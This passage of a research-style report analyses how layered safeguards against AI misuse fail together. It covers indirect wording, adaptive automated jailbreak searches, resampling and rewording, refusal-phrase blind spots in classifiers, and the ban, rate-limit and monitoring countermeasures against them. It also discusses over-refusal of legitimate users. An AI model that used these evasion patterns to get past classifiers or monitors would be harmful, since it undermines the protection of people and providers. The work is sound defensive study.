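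Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations to resemble those for blunter wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. This is strong evidence of a shared cause in one classifier, but Karne acknowledges that it doesn't rule out other influences.

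Developers can reduce the dependence between safeguards through training, but this can also lead to more harmless requests being flagged. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of directness, it caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%. It also flagged about 9% of harmless requests that contained an alarming word, up from 0.4%.

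Classifiers that read responses may share a different weakness with refusal training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two datasets used to train such classifiers, almost every response containing a refusal phrase was labeled harmless. But a response can contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content. A classifier that has learned to treat refusal phrases as a sign of harmlessness could therefore miss some responses in which refusal training only partly worked.

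### Do more varied layers help?

Adding more monitors of the same kind did little in Karne's tests. Among seven monitors, including three that read the model's internal activations, 15 of 21 pairs missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Blocking a request if either monitor in a pair flagged it never beat the best monitor alone when both setups had the same 1% limit on false alarms. Each monitor in the pair had to be less sensitive to stay within the limit, which canceled the benefit of having two.

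*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested whether monitors that read a model's activations catch harmful prompts that its refusals miss, using 15 open models. Monitors that read activations just before the response began caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But this gain depended on each model's own decision to refuse, so such a monitor is a weak check on a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Monitors that read activations at the end of the user's request depended much less on that decision but caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did, so developers may have to accept lower accuracy to get a more independent monitor.

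Safeguards used together can do better when they work in very different ways. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check the actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

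The result for rules and judges is encouraging but doesn't prove independence. It rests on seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they weren't written to cover, so a layer can be fairly independent and still stop little. Yang also found that improving only the rules cut their miss rate by a fifth but stopped no additional actions that a panel of three judges had missed. All the actions came from fixed test sets, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards.

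### When an attacker adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, with an automated search that adapted to each one. On 100 harmful requests, the search succeeded 74% of the time with no added safeguard. A classifier reduced the success rate to 3%, but the other six safeguards, tested separately, left it between 65% and 75%.

Multiplying those six rates gives a predicted chance of about 14% that an attack gets past all six safeguards. But all six had failed separately on the same 47% of requests, and a direct attack on the six together succeeded on 57%. The strongest safeguard had allowed 65% on its own, so the other five added much less protection than the 14% figure would imply.

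Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers. Randomness in the attack probably explains part of it. Two separate runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of requests, but the correlation of 0.62 between them implies that both succeeded on only about 67%. The attack can therefore succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in another by chance, even when there are no safeguards to interact.

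The same correlation makes it hard to attribute joint failures to any particular pair of safeguards. No pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the results of two runs against the unprotected model. Excluding pairs with the classifier, differences in how easily the requests succeeded explained 71% of the average association between safeguards. This share depends on the model, and was 34% on Llama 2, another model from 2023.

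How well the classifier worked depended on the attack. A second automated attack got past it 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, using about a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who measured dependence with only the first attack would have badly misjudged what the classifier contributes.

### Choosing a default

The most cautious default is to assume that layers fail together as often as their miss rates allow. The joint miss rate is then min(a, b), the miss rate of the best layer alone. This never understates the risk for a fixed population of attempts, provided the layers don't alter each other's input. But it treats weaker layers as adding no protection, so a provider that chose its safeguards on this basis might discard a useful one. For Yang's rules and judge, it would give a joint miss rate of 10.5%, about eight times the measured value.

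For ordinary users, a measured value with a margin for error is usually better. The joint miss rate of refusal training and a response classifier is the rate at which the model gives a harmful response times the rate at which the classifier misses those responses. This calculation doesn't assume that the two safeguards fail independently, but the analyst has to test the classifier on harmful responses that got past refusal training, not on harmful text in general.

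Suppose the model gives harmful responses to 300 of 30,000 attempts, or 1%, and the classifier misses six of them. The classifier's measured miss rate is 2%, with an upper limit of about 4% at 95% confidence if the responses are independent. Using that upper limit, both safeguards fail on 0.04% of attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 4%. With a modest test, we can therefore replace a range of 1% to 63% with a usable estimate. The test should use attempts that real people wrote after refusals, because Karne's results show how strongly wording can affect both layers at once.

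Proving that layers are independent is much harder than finding a good enough upper limit on their joint miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that two layers have a joint miss rate of no more than 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no joint misses. Those attempts measure the joint rate directly, so the tester no longer needs to assume independence.

Treating attempts as independent is already cautious if requests differ in difficulty but p stays constant for each request. An analyst with no better data on ordinary users can therefore assume strong dependence between layers and independence between attempts, which gives 63% in the two-layer example. This is no longer cautious if users learn, which can raise p itself, or if they try different wordings without repeating any. Without further information, only the 100% bound covers the case of different wordings.

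Measurements from ordinary use are a poor guide to how well layered safeguards resist attackers, because an attacker can concentrate on whatever both layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards directly, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. For those pairs, the worst-case assumption about dependence, a joint miss rate of min(a, b), would have been about right. But a and b must be measured under attack, because min(a, b) calculated from ordinary traffic does not limit how often an attacker can succeed.

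A safety case should state whether its risk estimate comes from testing the safeguards together or from multiplying their separate miss rates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the effort a red team needs to evade a developer's safeguards as an input to a model of how far those safeguards deter misuse. If the red team attacks all the safeguards together, its results already reflect any dependence between them. A safety case that multiplies separate miss rates should justify assuming independence and report the risk if the safeguards failed together. If that risk is acceptable, the developer doesn't need to measure the dependence.

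## Which limits on retrying reduce the risk?

A provider can lower p by improving its safeguards. It can also limit how often people retry, make a second attempt more likely to fail if the first did, or reduce the harm that follows a success. The table compares some of these changes for the population of 1,000 users described earlier, using p = 1% throughout, with r = 0.5 for the 990 casual users and r = 0.99 for the ten persistent ones. As before, the last column assumes that one in 1,000 successful casual users and one in ten successful persistent users would hurt someone with the content.

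| Change | Casual user's chance of success | Persistent user's chance of success | Expected successes | Expected harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 50% | 25 | 0.52 |
| p cut from 1% to 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 3 | 0.09 |
| At most ten attempts per user | 2.0% | 9% | 21 | 0.11 |
| 5% chance of a ban after each failure | 1.9% | 15% | 20 | 0.16 |
| The same, but half of banned users return | 1.9% | 23% | 21 | 0.24 |

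A cap of ten attempts hardly affects casual users, most of whom leave after one or two, so total successes fall only from 25 to about 20. But the cap prevents nearly as much harm as a safeguard ten times as good, because almost all the harm in this example comes from persistent users. The case for limiting retries therefore depends heavily on whether persistent users are more likely than others to act on the content. If they were not, the cap would prevent about 17% of the harm and the better safeguard 88%.

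### Stopping users after a failure

Let q be the chance that the provider stops a user after a failed attempt, for example by closing the account. The user now makes another attempt only if they want to and the provider hasn't stopped them, so r becomes r(1 − q). The chance of eventual success is then

P = p / (1 − r(1 − q)(1 − p)).

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a user who fails has a 99% chance of trying again. The user's chance of eventually succeeding is about 50%. If each failure also carries a 5% chance of a ban, that falls to 14.5%. To match this by improving the safeguards alone, the provider would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.17%. A small chance of a ban has a large effect because persistent users fail many times. A user who fails 20 times has a 64% chance of being banned.

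This calculation assumes that banned users never return. If half of them return with new accounts, the effective q is 2.5% and P is 22.5%. If they all return, bans only delay them. Some may move to another service instead. That improves the first provider's figures, but it lowers the overall risk only if the other service is at least as hard to get past. If it is easier, a ban could raise that person's chance of success.

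In practice, q probably isn't constant. Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, described earlier, an organization gets a warning before it loses access, so its first few failures carry little risk of a ban and later ones carry much more. That works more like a cap on attempts than a fixed q.

Outsiders can't calculate q from published enforcement figures either, because they would need to know how many users had a request refused and how many of those Anthropic then banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, but also for breaches of its terms of service and for being created in unsupported locations. The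 2025 edition mentions only the usage policy, so part of the sixteenfold rise may come from counting more kinds of ban.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can send in a given time. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) discusses people who copy a model by training another one on its responses. According to the paper, the number of queries they can make depends partly on quotas, rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity, and their ability to get around these controls.

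Daily message limits restrict scripts much more than people. At 100 messages a day, a script needs 100 days to make 10,000 attempts, while someone who rewords a request ten times stays well under the limit. A limit low enough to stop that person would also interrupt ordinary conversations, unless it counted only refused requests.

A daily limit delays further attempts but doesn't cap the total if the user can return the next day. The delay can still help, because some users will lose interest, which lowers r, and the provider has more time to find and fix the weakness. ASR@N counts a success the same whether it comes on the first attempt or the Nth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that discounts each success by the number of extra attempts it took.

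Ending a conversation limits retries even less. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end chats in its consumer apps, mainly as part of its research on whether AI systems have welfare that matters morally. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset…* (2025), the models should do this only when a user asks, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect the conversation. They should not do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

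The user can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The measure therefore does not limit the number of attempts. It mainly changes the conversation history in the model's context, which can lower or raise p.

### Making refusals repeatable

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to remove some of the randomness that makes resampling work. The software first has the model begin a response at temperature 0. If the opening matches a known form of refusal, the model finishes the response at temperature 0 and the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the opening and samples a response normally.

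The experiment covered seven open models and 2,650 prompts, with ten responses to each prompt at each of three temperatures. Among prompts that a model refused at temperature 0, the method raised the average share of responses that were still refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. Over ten attempts, the share of these prompts that got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% across models without the method, and from 1.5% to 11.9% with it. At temperature 1, which is closer to what commercial services use, the range fell from 3.2–17.2% to 1.3–9.6%.

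The method also adds only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical waiting time for prompts that the models didn't refuse. But the results measure refusals rather than harm. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and a response that isn't a refusal may contain nothing dangerous.

Repeatable refusals protect much less against rewording than against resending the same wording. Suppose that 1% of the possible wordings of a request succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 0.5% of the time. Someone who picks a wording at random and sends it 100 times has about a 40% chance of at least one success. If the provider makes the other wordings fail every time, that chance drops to about 1%, which is the chance of having picked a wording that often works. Someone who tries 100 different wordings still has a 45% chance, down from 67%, because they will probably come across one that often works.

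Hughes and colleagues found that randomly altered prompts still worked at temperature 0. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no protection when the model's temperature-0 response isn't a refusal. The method also preserves mistaken refusals, so a person with a legitimate request can no longer get an answer by asking again.

### Judging attempts together

To make rewording less effective, a provider has to recognize the same aim in different words. One way is to have a classifier read the whole conversation. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* replaced the classifier that read only prompts with one that judges each response in the context of the conversation. This can lower p by revealing harm that isn't visible in the prompt or the response alone. It can also make attempts in the same conversation more dependent on each other, because the classifier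 sees the earlier refused requests, but starting a new conversation removes this second effect.

Anthropic paid people to attack successive versions of the system and look for high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
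| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Final version, with added monitoring of the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates look much better for the newer systems, but the counts are small. At the old rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, with roughly a one in five chance of finding two or fewer. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for later tests. Since the participants were deliberately looking for attacks that worked on many questions, the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user's rewording succeeds on a single question.

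Monitoring across conversations covers users who retry in a new conversation. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector for people who spread a harmful project over several sessions that each look innocent. The detector reads only the AI system's responses, records which capabilities those responses demonstrated in each session, and combines the records for each user. Applied to retries, this would measure what a user obtained rather than how often they asked, so repeated unsuccessful requests would not make a user look more dangerous.

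*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups each request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught cyberattacks split across several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, and it added little delay to about 99% of requests.

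The monitor was designed for divided tasks rather than retries. But two months of testing by people trying to defeat it showed that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. Someone who rewords the same request from a new account leaves a similar pattern, so this kind of monitoring could restore some of the effect that bans lose when people open new accounts.

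Real traffic would be a harder test for the monitor, whose advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and harmful conversations are presumably much rarer on a public service. The standard monitor caught essentially all attacks within a single conversation, but also raised false alarms in 5% of harmless sessions. A provider could use such a monitor to choose conversations for closer inspection, but not to ban people automatically.

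### From an attacker's time to a risk estimate

Limits on retrying are most useful when a harmful project needs many successes. If a user succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 1%), has a 99% chance of retrying after each failure (r = 0.99), and needs three separate pieces of content, starting afresh on each, the chance of getting all three is about 13%. A 5% chance of a ban after each failure reduces this to 0.3%, a far larger proportional reduction than for a single success. The real benefit could be smaller, because this calculation assumes that a method that worked for one piece doesn't help with the next.

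The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses a similar idea and concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The hypothetical developer first has a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes.

During this test, the developer tells red-team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. It doesn't ban them, because constant bans would leave less time to search for weaknesses. The developer decides how much time to add by having another team try to get past the identity checks that make new accounts hard to open. A ban is therefore a delay in the model, and this accounts for returning users better than a fixed q does.

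Let n be the number of harmful requests fulfilled, Q the number a novice would complete per day without safeguards, and E(n) the total time spent getting past safeguards, including bans. If S(t) is the chance that the project succeeds after t days, the model assumes

S_with safeguards(n/Q + E(n)) = S_without safeguards(n/Q).

The novice makes the same progress, but later. Suppose a project needs 40 answers and the novice could get two a day without safeguards, so it would take 20 days. If retries add 28 days and four bans delay the novice by three days each, the same progress takes 60 days. If 30% of people who start such a project would work on it for 20 days but only 5% would work on it for 60, safeguards reduce the number who get that far by a factor of six.

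The developer estimates annual risk by averaging the chance of success over the time people are willing to spend, and multiplying by the number of projects per year and the damage from a successful one. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system to get the risk the system adds.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. If novices can easily find a refused answer in a textbook, the safeguards delay them less than the red team's results suggest. Another is that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. The developer must also know that its red team is at least as capable as a typical novice and that its test requests represent what novices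 would really ask.

The model also treats projects as independent, although one person could publish a method that helps everyone. To deal with this, the developer keeps testing after release and simulates what would happen if all safeguards suddenly failed. In the paper's example, the risk crosses the acceptable limit three months later, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month has enough time. The developer might not have enough time if the harm takes only a few days or a few answers. The safety case therefore fits long projects much better than a single dangerous answer to someone who rewords a question for ten minutes. The paper describes the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

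### The cost to legitimate users

People with legitimate requests also retry, because safeguards refuse some of those requests by mistake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied 2,390 messages that students sent to AI models during a competition in which they defended computer networks against professional attackers. The models included two from 2024. The students' questions about malware, passwords and weaknesses in their own systems were all legitimate, so any refusal on safety grounds was a mistake, and a student under attack would have had good reason to try again.

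A ban policy aimed at persistent attackers can seriously harm such users. Suppose a legitimate user has a 20% chance of getting an answer on each attempt and r = 0.9. Without bans, the user eventually gets an answer 71% of the time. If the provider applies the same q of 5% to this user, that falls to 63%, and about one such user in eight loses their account.

Successful appeals are a poor guide to how often accounts are banned by mistake. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Some people who are banned by mistake never appeal, so 0.4% may be too low. The 11% may be too high for bans in general, since people who have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal.

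Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless users if few of the users it watches are dangerous. Suppose 100,000 users repeat a refused request and 100 of them want to cause harm. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful users and 2% of the others would flag 90 harmful users and 1,998 harmless ones, so 96% of the flagged users would be harmless. If it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless users, about 69% of the flagged users would still be harmless.

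Waiting for a second flag helps only if the monitor's mistakes are independent. If they are, most users flagged twice are harmful (about 81, compared with 40 harmless users). But a pharmacist who asks the same question about overdoses twice will probably trigger the same false alarm twice. In that case, the second flag adds almost no evidence, and a "three strikes" rule would punish the pharmacist because the monitor repeated the same mistake.

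A flag can lead to a second check instead of a punishment. In Anthropic's newest classifier system, a low-compute first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate one, and the full system flags only 0.05%. Most people who trigger the first check would therefore still get their answer. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also penalizes accounts gradually, with a temporary suspension and a warning before a ban.

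For borderline requests, asking the user to clarify is often better than a bare refusal or a penalty. A legitimate user knows why they need the information, but may not realize that saying so would help. If the model only refuses, the user has to guess at other wordings, which makes them look more like an attacker.

In the experiment by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, clarification led to more useful answers but also, on some models, to many more harmful ones, which is the main objection to it. Clarification is therefore suitable only when the user's purpose should change the answer. For content too dangerous to give to any anonymous user, the model should say plainly that no explanation will change the result. It can offer safer help without revealing which words triggered the refusal, since that would help someone improve their next attempt.

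A clear explanation also makes persistence stronger evidence that a user is harmful. In the example above, suppose that 90% of the flagged harmless users stop after the explanation, compared with 30% of the harmful ones. About 200 harmless users and 63 harmful ones remain, so the share who are harmful rises from 4% to 24%. That would justify closer monitoring or a human review, but an automatic ban would still mostly affect harmless users.
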